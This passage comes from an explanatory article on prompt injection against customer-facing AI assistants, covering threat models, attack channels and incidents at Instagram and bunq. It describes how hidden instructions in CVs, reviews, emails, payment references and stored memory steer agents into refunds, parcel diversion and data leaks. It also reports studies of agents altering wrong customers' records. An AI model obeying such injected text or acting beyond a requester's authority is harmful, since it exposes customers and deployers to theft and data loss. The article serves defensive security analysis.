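# Prompt injection in customer-facing AI assistants: threat models and designs that assume defences fail

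## Why can a customer's message act as an instruction to the system?

Prompt injection is a security weakness in software that relies on language models, which are programs that write text by continuing the text they receive. It occurs when someone supplies text as data and the model treats it as an instruction, against the wishes of the organisation that runs the software or the person who uses it. The weakness matters most where strangers can write to the software and the software can take actions. Shops, airlines and banks use language models to answer questions from the public, change bookings, issue refunds and recover locked accounts.

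An *assistant* is the model together with the ordinary software around it. The *deployer* is the organisation that offers the assistant to the public and is responsible for it. The *customer* is the member of the public who talks to it, honestly or not. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications for the third year in a row. Recorded incidents were relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The ranking is based largely on how these systems work, which is easiest to see by following one question through an assistant.

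### One question on its way through an assistant

Suppose a customer of an online shoe shop writes that her parcel has not arrived and asks whether she can still get a refund. Before her message reaches the model, the shop's software adds the *system prompt*, the deployer's standing instructions, in front of it. These might tell the model to be polite, to discuss only orders and to offer refunds only within thirty days. The software may also search the shop's help pages and add the passages that best match her question.

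The model reads all this and produces text. If the answer depends on the state of her order, that text is a request for a *tool*, a function the model can have the surrounding software run. The software recognises the request, looks up the order and appends the result to everything that came before. The model then continues the longer text, perhaps with a request for the refund tool or a reply to the customer. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle as a loop of six steps: receive the prompts, retrieve documents, reason, generate a tool call, run it, and return the result for the next pass.

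The model only writes text and has no direct access to the order database or the shop's bank account. The shop's software acts on that text, often with the shop's access rights, which are far wider than the customer's. The *context*, meaning all the text the model reads before it produces its next output, grows with every pass. By the time a refund request appears, the context may include text from the deployer, the customer and others, such as a courier who typed a delivery note into the order record. Text that neither the deployer nor the current customer wrote is *third-party content*.

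A programmer handles these pieces as a list of separate items, each labelled with its role, such as system, user or tool. Before the model receives them, software converts the whole list into a single sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text stored as numbers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a library that developers use to run models, says the chat "is still just a sequence of tokens". The role labels remain only as more tokens in that sequence, reserved markers that show where one speaker's turn ends and another's begins.

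OpenAI (2025) published a worked example for its gpt-oss models in which the whole conversation is a single unbroken string. The string starts with a system message that gives the date and some settings, followed by the developer's instructions, which ask for a friendly tone and list three functions. It continues with a user's question about the weather in San Francisco, the model's working notes, its call to a weather function, the returned temperature of 20 degrees, and a marker that opens the model's next turn. The developer's instruction about tone and the temperature from the weather service therefore reach the model through the same channel.

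The markers affect the model's behaviour because it was trained on them. Hugging Face shows two models tuned from the same base model that use different markers for a user's turn; either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the software leaves out the marker that opens a reply, a model may carry on writing the user's message instead of answering it. OpenAI's format also ranks the roles in case of conflict, with the system message at the top and tool results at the bottom, and the model has to learn this ranking too. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking more by how a passage sounds than by the label around it. Whoever writes the passage can therefore influence that judgement, even though the deployer's software controls the label.

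### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was told to translate a passage but instead followed an instruction inside it. A longer prompt that warned the model about this trick also failed. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem "prompt injection" and argued that it was a security flaw. Developers were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed, and the user's text could override those instructions. That same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered any post about remote work. People soon wrote posts that made it publish its own instructions and inappropriate statements.

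Those strangers' posts were *direct injection*, in which the customer puts the injected text into the conversation. In *indirect injection*, the text arrives in third-party content. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described indirect injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on purpose-built applications. It argued that attackers can reach users remotely through a model that retrieves outside content and can call other services. For example, suppose a recruiter's screening tool uses a model to score each CV against the job requirements. A candidate with no access to the tool could hide a sentence in their CV that leads the model to recommend an interview.

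Research has given the two forms unequal attention. Wang and colleagues observe that work on agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) generally trusts the user's prompt as well as the system prompt, and treats only what the tools return as untrusted. That suits a personal assistant, which works for the person typing, but a shop's assistant works for the shop, and the person typing is a stranger who may want something the shop would refuse. A defence that inspects only tool results therefore does not protect against attacks in the customer's own messages.

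In direct injection, the word "data" also obscures the fact that a customer's message is supposed to have some force as an instruction. If a customer asks the assistant to cancel her order, it should do so, but she has no authority to change the refund policy or open another customer's account. One message can contain both kinds of request, so the distinction that matters to the deployer depends as much on what she is allowed to ask for as on whether she is giving an instruction.

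### The difference from a jailbreak

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are different attacks, though people often use the terms as synonyms. A jailbreak targets the safety rules that a model's maker built into it, such as a rule against helping to make a weapon. Prompt injection targets the application that a deployer has built on top of the model. According to a March 2024 post in Willison's collection *Prompt injection* (2025), an attack is prompt injection only if somebody has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

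According to Willison, the usual harm from a jailbreak is an embarrassing screenshot. The harm from a prompt injection depends on what the application can access, so it may be minor for a translation tool but serious for a system that holds confidential records and can act on them.

Prompt injection and jailbreaks also call for different defences. A filter trained on jailbreaks looks for objectionable content. A request to refund a particular order, or to send sales figures to a particular address, contains none, and whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it. A product that screens well for jailbreaks may therefore do little to protect a shop from prompt injection.

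Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Many deployers write safety rules into the system prompt, where an injection can override them, and some jailbreaking techniques also defeat defences against injection. By 2024, Willison himself suspected it was too late to rescue the distinction in common usage. It is still useful to deployers, because they can expect the model's maker to work on jailbreaks, but only they know which refunds are improper.

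### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an old and well-understood attack on databases. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds each command by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL. The database's parser, which breaks the command into its parts, then has no way to distinguish the developer's text from the visitor's. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the username box can delete the table of users.

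Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The developer sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a value, even if it reads like a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one field for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a GPT-3 model with two such fields, and that the model still followed instructions placed in the data field. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that separating the two was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

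The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, turned this doubt into official guidance in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by its technical director for platforms research, David C, addresses security professionals who, in his experience, think the two problems are the same. He agrees that they are similar, because in both a system runs data that somebody supplied as an instruction. This is also true of several other classic flaws.

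He argues that those older flaws have remedies because a database already treats commands and values differently. An engineer can enforce that difference, and the remedy then holds whatever an attacker types. He finds no such difference to enforce inside a language model, where "there is only ever 'next token'". The model predicts what comes next from all the text so far, and a sentence from the system prompt enters that prediction in the same way as a sentence from a CV.

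Developers can try to detect injections, train a model to prioritise its proper instructions, or mark which passages are data. David C objects that each of these methods adds a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not itself make one. He concludes that there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

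His urgency comes from the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases but few owners had protected them. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims at the time. It took a decade of breaches before better defaults made the attack rare, and SQL injection, at least, had a complete remedy.

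The problem is also harder because deployers often want retrieved text to influence what the assistant does, whereas no website wants a username to influence which command its database runs. If the help page gives a longer return period for faulty shoes, for example, the model should apply it. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent and report that many defences look effective in standard tests because they suppress this influence, but then fail on tasks that require it. Even a perfect separation between instructions and data, if someone built one, would block some of the assistant's proper work.

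### An inherently confusable deputy

David C proposes a different comparison, the *confused deputy*. This is a program that has more authority than the person making a request and misuses that authority on the person's behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its users a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, and users could name a file where the compiler should write its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and Tymshare kept its billing records. When a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, the operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

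Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The compiler acted for both the company and the user, with some authority from each, and could not indicate which authority it was using for a given write. Tymshare first let the compiler choose between the two, which worked but soon proved too simple for programs with more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred *capabilities*. A capability is a kind of key that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a key to the output file, and since no user held a key to the billing file, no user could direct the compiler's output there.

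The shoe shop's assistant is in a similar position. It can issue refunds and the customer cannot, but what she writes influences which refunds it requests. This comparison fits direct prompt injection better than the one with SQL injection does, because it concerns whose authority a request relies on and allows for legitimate requests.

The fix for Hardy's confused deputy doesn't carry over to language models. His compiler had one piece of code for statistics and another for debugging notes, so an engineer could tie each to its own authority. A model produces its request for the refund tool from the whole context at once, and nothing in the request reliably records whose sentence prompted it. This is why David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises deployers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider whether a system that cannot tolerate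 the remaining risk should use a language model at all.

Human clerks can be misled too, and OpenAI hopes its agent will earn the trust people give a human colleague. When the company launched a web browser with a built-in agent in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that people should eventually be able to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. He also called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Willison replied that a colleague who abuses such trust faces consequences and a model does not. Clerks and assistants also differ in scale, because a sentence that misleads one clerk may fail with the next, whereas every conversation with the assistant runs on the same model.

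David C rightly hedges the NCSC's argument with "may never" and "a good chance", because he reasons from how current models work and does not prove that no future design could do better. Within that limit the argument is sound, because any separation a model keeps between its deployer's instructions and other people's text is a learned tendency, not a guarantee. According to OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, describing the required output format in the prompt influences the model but does not ensure that it complies, so a developer who needs certainty must enforce the format with separate code. Similarly, a thirty-day limit on refunds that exists only in the system prompt influences the model but does not ensure that it applies the limit.

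Models ignore many injections, and the success rate varies with the model, the defence and the attacker's persistence. Willison thinks such rates offer little reassurance, because attackers will look for the one per cent of cases that a 99 per cent effective fix misses. Whether that one per cent is tolerable surely depends on whether a successful attack produces a rude poem or empties an account. The argument also applies only to the model. Ordinary software sits between the model's request for a refund and the payment, and it can check who has logged in and what that person is entitled to, using rules that the wording of a message cannot change.

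## Who can put text in front of the model, and what could each of them gain?

A threat model is a written account of what an attacker could want from a system, who that attacker might be, how they could reach it and how bad the result could be. Lists of known attacks on language models, such as OWASP's, describe general dangers, and each company has to work out which ones apply to it. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for doing this that starts with the company's assets. The deployer lists what the assistant can reach and rates the damage if somebody read, altered or blocked each item. The deployer then identifies who has both a motive and a way in, and leaves out anyone without a way in, however skilled they are.

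### What an attacker could want

An attacker could gain five things through a customer-facing assistant: money, customer records, control of accounts, promises made in the company's name and use of its computing budget. The money could come as refunds, discounts or credit. The records include names, addresses, order histories and staff notes about customers. Control of an account is worth more than a single record, because whoever changes the password or email address can log in later as the customer.

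The assistant speaks for the company, both in what it promises and in the messages it sends. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) examines ten applications, including a furniture retailer's chatbot. One risk it lists for that chatbot is that a customer gets it to say something off-topic or disparaging and publishes the screenshot. In health care and finance, even a remark about a competitor may break advertising rules. A company's name also makes messages believable. Heaton (2026) reports in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* that one researcher got customer-service chatbots to send what amounted to phishing emails from the companies' own addresses.

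An attacker can waste the deployer's computing budget even if the assistant has no tools, because the deployer pays for every reply. Brejlová reports in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* ("Your company chatbot may be working for hackers") that strangers can use simple customer chatbots as a substitute for a paid AI service.

For assets behind a tool, David C suggests estimating the maximum loss by assuming the attacker has direct access to the tool. A deployer can do this without predicting what anyone will write. The estimate doesn't cover attackers using up the company's computing budget or getting the assistant to make commitments on the company's behalf, which are both possible as soon as the assistant can reply.

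### Four pairs of attacker and victim

The most familiar case is a customer who attacks the deployer, for example to get a refund after the deadline or a discount that nobody offered. This is direct injection. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that it takes no special privileges, since anyone who can type into the assistant can try it. The customer can gain from this because a shop's assistant can do things that the customer cannot. By contrast, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an email and calendar assistant whose user gains nothing by attacking it, because it has only her own access.

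A customer may also attack other customers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that in a poorly built version of the furniture chatbot, a customer could get the model to try to return somebody else's order. They also warn that a person using a booking assistant might try to learn when somebody else has booked. The deployer loses little directly from such attacks, but it is responsible for the data.

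A third party can use an indirect injection to attack the customer who is using the assistant. Brodt and colleagues note that one poisoned source can affect everyone whose assistant reads it, so the attack can spread without further effort. In a test case from *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026), a shopper asks an agent to buy a smart watch, and a product review contains text meant to make the agent change the password of her shopping account.

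The victim of an attack may see nothing wrong. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built StakeBench, a benchmark based on a working online shop, and sorted attacks by who bears the harm. They tested two browser agents, each with two models from 2025, on 3,168 attacked tasks. Indirect injections aimed at the shopper reached their goal in about half of the runs but disrupted the shopper's own task in fewer than a fifth. Those aimed at sellers, such as malicious cancellations, succeeded in 57 to 60 per cent of runs. These agents worked for the shopper, so the rates do not carry over to a shop's own assistant. Sorting attacks by victim is still useful there, and a marketplace should count its sellers among the possible victims.

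The last case is an outsider who attacks staff. The recruiter whose screening tool reads a hostile CV is one example. In customer service, a complaint can reach an employee whose internal assistant summarises it with an employee's access rights. Such an attack can also harm customers, as in a case that Van hamme and colleagues describe. A developer runs a small booking platform, and his personal AI agent reads the support email and can query the customer database. A customer sends an email with hidden instructions, and the agent looks up other customers' records and sends them out.

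One company can face all four cases because its assistant reads text from all these people and acts with the company's authority for each of them. A shop's assistant might answer a customer's question, look up her order, summarise reviews of a pair of shoes and pass the conversation to the support team. The customer, the reviewer and the support employee have different roles, but they all deal with the same model and tools.

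A new feature can add a new kind of attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rate the risk from the furniture retailer's retrieved data as low, assuming it contains no product reviews. Without reviews, the data is all written by employees, and the company could presumably find out which of them had planted something. If a retailer later adds review summaries, anyone who can post a review can put text in front of the model, and the low rating no longer applies.

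### The channels and the people who write to them

A channel is any route by which text enters the model's context. For each channel, the deployer needs to know who can write to it and whether the company knows who that person is.

*Chat* carries the customer's own words. Many assistants answer general questions from anyone, and before login the company may know nothing about the customer. *Voice transcripts* carry the caller's words after software has turned them into text. They may also include the speech of people nearby, and a phone number is weak evidence of who is calling.

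*Uploaded files and images* often contain text that the uploader didn't write. A customer who uploads an invoice, for example, submits a stranger's text under her own name. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports that a bank at first judged that a flaw in its chatbot affected only the user's own session, although strangers could reach it through invoices and payment references.

A picture can also steer a model when the text around it is harmless. In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues altered only the product photo of one soft-drink pack in the StakeBench shop. Without customer ratings on the page, the agent chose that pack 77 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent. With a low rating beside the altered photo, it chose the pack 23 per cent of the time.

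*Form fields* hold names, gift messages and delivery notes. The writer may be the customer, a courier or a friend who ordered a present, and the form seldom checks which. The text can stay in a record for months before anyone asks the assistant about the order.

*Email* is open to anyone who knows the address, and the sender's name is weak evidence of who sent it. In the research Heaton describes, a forged sender address was enough to make a chatbot treat a stranger's request as a customer's.

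*Reviews* come from anyone the site lets post. Some sites accept only verified buyers, but they are still strangers to other customers. A skilled attacker can control a summary of many reviews by contaminating one passage. *ObliInjection* (2025) reports that, in tests on Amazon reviews, a single contaminated segment made the summary give the attacker's chosen verdict in about 98 to 99 per cent of cases, whether that verdict was "useless", "average" or "amazing".

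*Payment references* are the short notes sent with bank transfers, so anyone who can send the victim money can write one. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) used a two-cent transfer to make a bank's assistant show its customer a fake request to log in again. Their company, Blue41, which sells monitoring for such assistants, lists merchant details, support messages and staff notes on customers as other fields that an assistant may retrieve. Banks check their account holders' identities, so the sender of a transfer may be easier to identify than any other writer discussed here. This helps investigators after an attack but doesn't make the text safe for the assistant to read.

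*Indexed web pages* can contain text from the site's operator or anyone who can post there. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 12,000 injections on 9,676 pages, fewer than one page in 100,000. Site operators had placed about 81 per cent of the injections. Another 18 per cent were in material that sites host for others, such as job advertisements, and 2 per cent were in comments and similar posts. An assistant that searches only the company's own pages avoids most of these writers, but some can still reach it through comments or sellers' listings on those pages.

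*Stored memory* is what an assistant saves about a customer for later conversations. Outsiders cannot read or write it directly, and the attacker in *Hidden in Memory* (2026) is also absent from the later conversation. This attacker controls only a document, web page, email or transcript that the customer brings in, and uses it to make the assistant save a false note as a genuine memory about the customer. The next conversation then starts with the attacker's text in the customer's stored memory.

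### What a login proves

A login is evidence of who a customer is, but she may still not be entitled to what she asks for. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a test conversation in which a customer's email and billing address match her record, which is enough to verify her under the company's policy. The same record marks her as a critical risk and puts her on a watchlist. The policy bars such customers from refunds and forbids the agent to tell her about these marks.

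In that conversation the customer had only given details that matched a record, which is weaker than logging in. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such matching can fail even when nobody is attacking. The researchers used simulated retail conversations in which the agent finds a customer by name and zip code, and added a second customer with the same name and zip code. The search tool returned only the first match. When the wrong customer came first, agents on 13 earlier models changed that customer's records or charged their payment method in about a quarter of 1,131 conversations, and revealed some of their data in more than nine out of ten. Two of the newest models still made wrong changes in about one conversation in five.

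Zhao and colleagues then had the search tool withhold every account until the customer gave a matching street address. The errors stopped, as the design guarantees for a truthful customer, and agents completed about as many tasks as they had with only one such customer. But the tool would answer anyone who knew the address, so they conclude that a real deployment needs proper authentication. For a shop, this means a name, postcode and order number copied from a discarded parcel should not be enough to get into a customer's account.

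Even reliable information about a person's rights has no effect unless something enforces it. *EAIR* (2026) describes tests in which one AI agent passes a request to another that can read protected records. The second agent could ask about authorisation, and the reply would state who the requester was and what they were allowed to receive. In 90 test runs, agents asked eight questions, all about business matters such as which fiscal year applied. The replies still included the requester's identity and rights, but no agent used this information to limit what it disclosed. The researchers deliberately made the set-up vulnerable by using a tool that did not check access to individual fields. Many deployers could build the same thing by accident if they leave that check to the model. The alternative is an *authorisation check*, ordinary code that decides whether a particular person may do a particular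 thing.

An authorisation check can pass even during an attack, because an honest customer may paste in hostile text. She might copy a message that claims to come from the courier and ask what it means, or try a "useful prompt" that she found on a forum. One of the main risks Beurer-Kellner and colleagues identify for the furniture chatbot is that somebody tricks the customer into entering text that makes the assistant look up her data and send it elsewhere. The check passes because she is logged in and allowed to see her own data or change her own address. Many published defences assume that whatever the user types can be trusted. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, note that pasted text makes this assumption false from the start.

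### How much skill and persistence to assume

Most injections that researchers find on the open web are crude. Google searched a large public archive of web pages and found pranks, attempts to promote a business and requests that AI systems stay away. The few attempts at theft or destruction were not very sophisticated. Khodayari and colleagues traced 95 per cent of the injections in their full collection to 54 templates, some of them aimed at customer-support agents. They also tested injections on 13 models, which complied in at most 8 per cent of trials, and in about 1 per cent or less when the input kept the structure of the web page.

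These surveys are weak evidence that attackers will be unskilled. Both began by searching for known phrases, so they would tend to miss attacks that are worded differently. They also cover public web pages, whereas a customer who wants a refund writes in a private chat. Google counted 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, and expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated as AI agents lower their cost. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint found coordinated campaigns, but that Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspects organised tooling. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. Once such tools are on sale, attackers can buy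 them instead of developing the skill themselves.

An attacker also needs little skill if the route is easy. Van hamme and colleagues compare an attacker's ability with the ability each route requires, and an easy route gets the top rating even for a weak attacker. They consider four sources of harm to the booking platform: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and an accident. The customer is the least skilled of the three attackers, but they call the customer the most realistic one because support email gives customers a legitimate way in.

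They then combine the ratings. Stealing the records takes two steps, steering the model and getting the data out. The easiest route sets the likelihood of each step. Since both steps must succeed, the less likely one sets the likelihood of the whole:

likelihood of the attack = the lowest, over all steps, of the highest likelihood among the routes for that step

Risk is this likelihood multiplied by the impact, each on a scale from 1 to 3. In the default set-up, both steps and the impact score 3, which gives the maximum risk of 9. If the developer makes every route out unlikely to work, the second step falls to 1 and the risk to 3. The first step stays at 3 whatever the developer does, because the agent's job is to read customers' emails. The scores rest on expert judgement and are less precise than they look, but the structure is useful because it lets a deployer assume that the steering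 succeeds and still distinguish a safe design from a dangerous one.

Researchers make different assumptions about what an attacker knows. *Hidden in Memory* assumes an attacker who knows neither the system prompt nor how the memory works. Narisetty and colleagues assume an *adaptive attack*, designed with knowledge of the defence and revised after each failure. The adaptive assumption is better for an assistant open to the public, because an attacker can become a customer and experiment. Someone who plants a review never sees the conversations it affects, but can open an account, ask for a summary of the reviews and check whether the attack worked.

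Assumptions about an attacker's access should stay narrow. In StakeBench, an indirect attacker can change only reviews, ratings and what sellers supply, not the system prompt or the agent's software. Wang and colleagues argue that a test giving the attacker wider powers would measure a threat that no real reviewer or seller poses. A deployer's threat model can likewise give each attacker only the channels that person can actually write to.

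An attacker who can keep trying is much more likely to succeed than the success rate for a single attempt suggests. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for adaptive indirect injection in coding tasks against Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic has since replaced. Attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance, the rates would have been 38 per cent with ten attempts and 99 per cent with a hundred. The measured figures are lower, so some targets evidently resist much better than others.

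The number of attempts to expect from an attacker depends on what each one costs. Chat messages are free, though the company may limit them. Posting a review may require a purchase, and putting text in a payment reference costs a cent or two. For a public assistant, it seems prudent to assume an attacker who can write only where outsiders normally write, but who has learned how the assistant behaves and can try hundreds of times.

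### The shoe shop, channel by channel

Suppose the online shoe shop's assistant answers questions about orders, changes delivery addresses, issues refunds and summarises reviews. Its developers built it in the simplest way, so the model can request every tool in every conversation, and the tools accept any order number. Refunds go back to the card used for the purchase. When support staff use the assistant for difficult cases, it has a higher refund limit and can also send emails. The table gives the worst outcome for each channel, assuming the injected text succeeds.

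| Channel | Writer | Reachable tools | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Any visitor, logged in or not | Order lookup, address change and refund, for any order | The visitor keeps the shoes and gets the money back, or diverts other customers' parcels |
| Uploaded files and images | The customer uploads them; anyone may have made them | The same | An honest customer uploads a stranger's document and loses her parcel |
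| Form fields | The buyer, a gift sender or a courier | The same, plus the staff tools if an employee opens the order | A delivery note triggers a large refund months later |
| Email to support | Anyone, under any name | Order lookup, staff refunds and outgoing email | The order histories of many customers leave the company |
| Reviews | Anyone with a shop account | All customer tools, in the conversation of whoever asks for a summary | Many customers' parcels go to the reviewer's address |
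| Payment references | Anyone who pays by bank transfer | The staff tools, when an employee matches payments to orders | The shop refunds orders that it should not |
| Indexed web pages | A shoe manufacturer, or an intruder on its site | All customer tools, when someone asks about that shoe | The assistant sends customers to a fraudulent site in the shop's name |
| Stored memory | Nobody directly; text from another channel ends up there | All customer tools, in that customer's later conversations | A false "usual address" diverts her next order |
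| Voice transcripts | The caller and anyone within earshot | The same as chat | A caller who knows a name and an order number diverts the parcel |

The address tool is more useful to a thief than the refund tool because it can send one customer's goods to someone else. Refunds return to the card that paid, so an attacker can profit only by refunding their own orders. A deployer who ranked the tools by the sums involved would probably wrongly rank the refund tool as more dangerous.

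Planting text in a review can do more damage than attacking through chat, because an attacker in chat has to hold a conversation for each attempt, while a planted review keeps working with no further effort. If 500 customers with open orders ask for a summary of the same shoe each day, and the planted text succeeds in one conversation in a hundred, the shop sends five parcels a day to the wrong address. It may not notice until customers complain, because each change of address came from a conversation with the customer who owned the order.

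If the developers restrict the address tool to the logged-in customer's own orders, an attacker in chat can no longer divert anyone else's parcel, and neither can the caller who knows an order number. The planted review still works, because the parcel it diverts belongs to the customer who asked for the summary.

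## What has gone wrong in deployed assistants?

A few lines of code would restrict the shoe shop's address tool to the customer's own orders. In spring 2026, Instagram's account recovery system lacked a similar check, and strangers used the AI support tool of Instagram's owner, Meta, to take over as many as 20,000 accounts. Three other cases, at the digital bank bunq, on a Microsoft platform and on a Salesforce platform, were demonstrations by researchers rather than real abuse, and the published accounts of them name no victims.

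### Instagram account recovery

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was bringing its AI support assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and that it would be able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Instagram users had reason to want this, because recovering a locked account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026).

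The intruders typed their text directly into the ordinary support chat. They named somebody else's account and asked the assistant to use an email address they controlled. The system sent a code or a link to that address, which they used to set a new password. As Quartz (2026) notes, they never needed access to the owner's registered mailbox.

Over the last weekend of May, pro-Iranian images and messages briefly appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Other intruders wanted the account names. Short names sell well, and the hackers claimed to have taken some with a combined resale value of more than $500,000. Victims told 404 Media that they could not reach a human at the company.

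The best source for the cause is Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter that one of its lawyers sent to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June. The recovery tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support, lets a locked-out user ask for a password reset link by email. Meta maintains that the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path". Because of that bug, the system did not properly verify that the address the person gave was the one registered to the account, and it sent the link to unregistered addresses instead of rejecting them.

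The missing check was therefore a comparison between two email addresses, which ordinary software can make without a language model. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, the system apparently relied on the account holder's physical location, and the intruders made their connections appear to come from the right area. Even a genuine location is poor evidence of ownership, because an account owner's neighbour would have nearly the same one.

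Meta disabled the tool on 31 May, the day it discovered the abuse, and cancelled every reset link the faulty path had produced. It also required affected users to prove their identity and choose new passwords. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. The repair will make recovery harder for some honest users, since people often need it because they have lost access to their old mailbox. They will need some other proof of ownership, which intruders can then try to fake.

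### How many accounts, and for how long

Meta's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, a breach date of 17 April and a discovery date of 31 May. By those dates, the abuse lasted just over six weeks. It may have started earlier, because Quartz cites reports that people were discussing the flaw on Telegram in March.

The end date is also in dispute. Meta announced on Monday 1 June that it had fixed the problem, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* describes more users losing access on Tuesday. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* relays a claim from a Telegram channel that Meta had only removed a button from the app and left the service behind it reachable. Meta contradicted this in its letter a few days later, saying it had removed the vulnerable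 code on 31 May. Some of the late reports may come from owners who discovered an earlier takeover, but that would not explain accounts taken over after the fix.

In the Nebraska letter, Meta gives 37 users in that state as an upper bound. The count includes everyone whose password was reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication and whose account an intruder had probably entered. Some of them may have been owners recovering their own accounts. SecurityWeek applies the same caveat to the total of 20,225, but this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* gives the total as "at least" 20,225, which reverses Meta's meaning.

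### Did two-factor authentication help?

Reports conflict on whether the attack bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Quartz and Android Authority reported that it did. According to Meta, an intruder could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who published a video of the method agreed with Meta. They had no obvious reason to understate what they could do.

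Most of the disagreement disappears if the password reset and the login are treated as separate steps. Meta's letter describes the second factor as an obstacle to logging in, but does not suggest that it prevented the reset. An owner with two-factor authentication could therefore find that a stranger had changed her password and conclude that the protection had failed, even though the stranger never got into the account.

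Contrary to Meta's explanation, Jane Manchun Wong, a software researcher known for studying unreleased features of apps, said that intruders took over a secondary account that had two-factor authentication enabled. Android Authority dates the takeover to after Meta's announced fix, so the intruders may have used another method. The evidence favours Meta's explanation for the great majority of users. But if Wong is right, Meta's figure is not an upper bound, because it covers only accounts without two-factor authentication.

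### Was it prompt injection?

Willison (2026) wrote in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, a short comment on 404 Media's article, that the case "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection. He advised against building a support bot that can hand over an account in one go.

His doubt is well founded if prompt injection means getting a model to disregard its deployer's instructions. Meta built the tool to take requests from people who could not log in and to send them reset links. The intruders asked for that service and lied about who they were. The published accounts do not describe the model disregarding any instruction. Impostors have long done the same to human support staff by telephone.

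The wider label is also defensible if a message counts as an attack whenever it asks for something the writer has no right to. A stranger's request to recover someone else's account fits that description, and Meta did not want the result. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher interviewed by Krebs on Security, grouped the case with attacks that work by persuading and tricking chatbots.

"Confused deputy" describes the case better than either label. The recovery system had the authority to reset anyone's password and used it for people who had no authority over the accounts. A model that resisted every prompt injection would still have passed on the intruders' requests, because they looked like honest users' requests. With a working address check, even a model fully under an intruder's control could only have sent the reset link to the owner.

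Meta's phrase "functioned as intended" may well be accurate about the conversational part of the tool. The intruders' videos are consistent with it, although only Meta can inspect the code. But Meta also decided to let a stranger complete a whole account recovery in one chat, with only a single comparison to stop them from taking over somebody else's account. Willison criticises that decision, and fixing the bug does not address the criticism.

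### A two-cent transfer at bunq

Unlike the Instagram case, the bunq case was unmistakably prompt injection and has no known victim. bunq is a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. In a demonstration that Vissers and Van hamme published in April 2026, a transfer of 0.02 euros had no effect until the target opened the banking app and asked the assistant about recent transactions.

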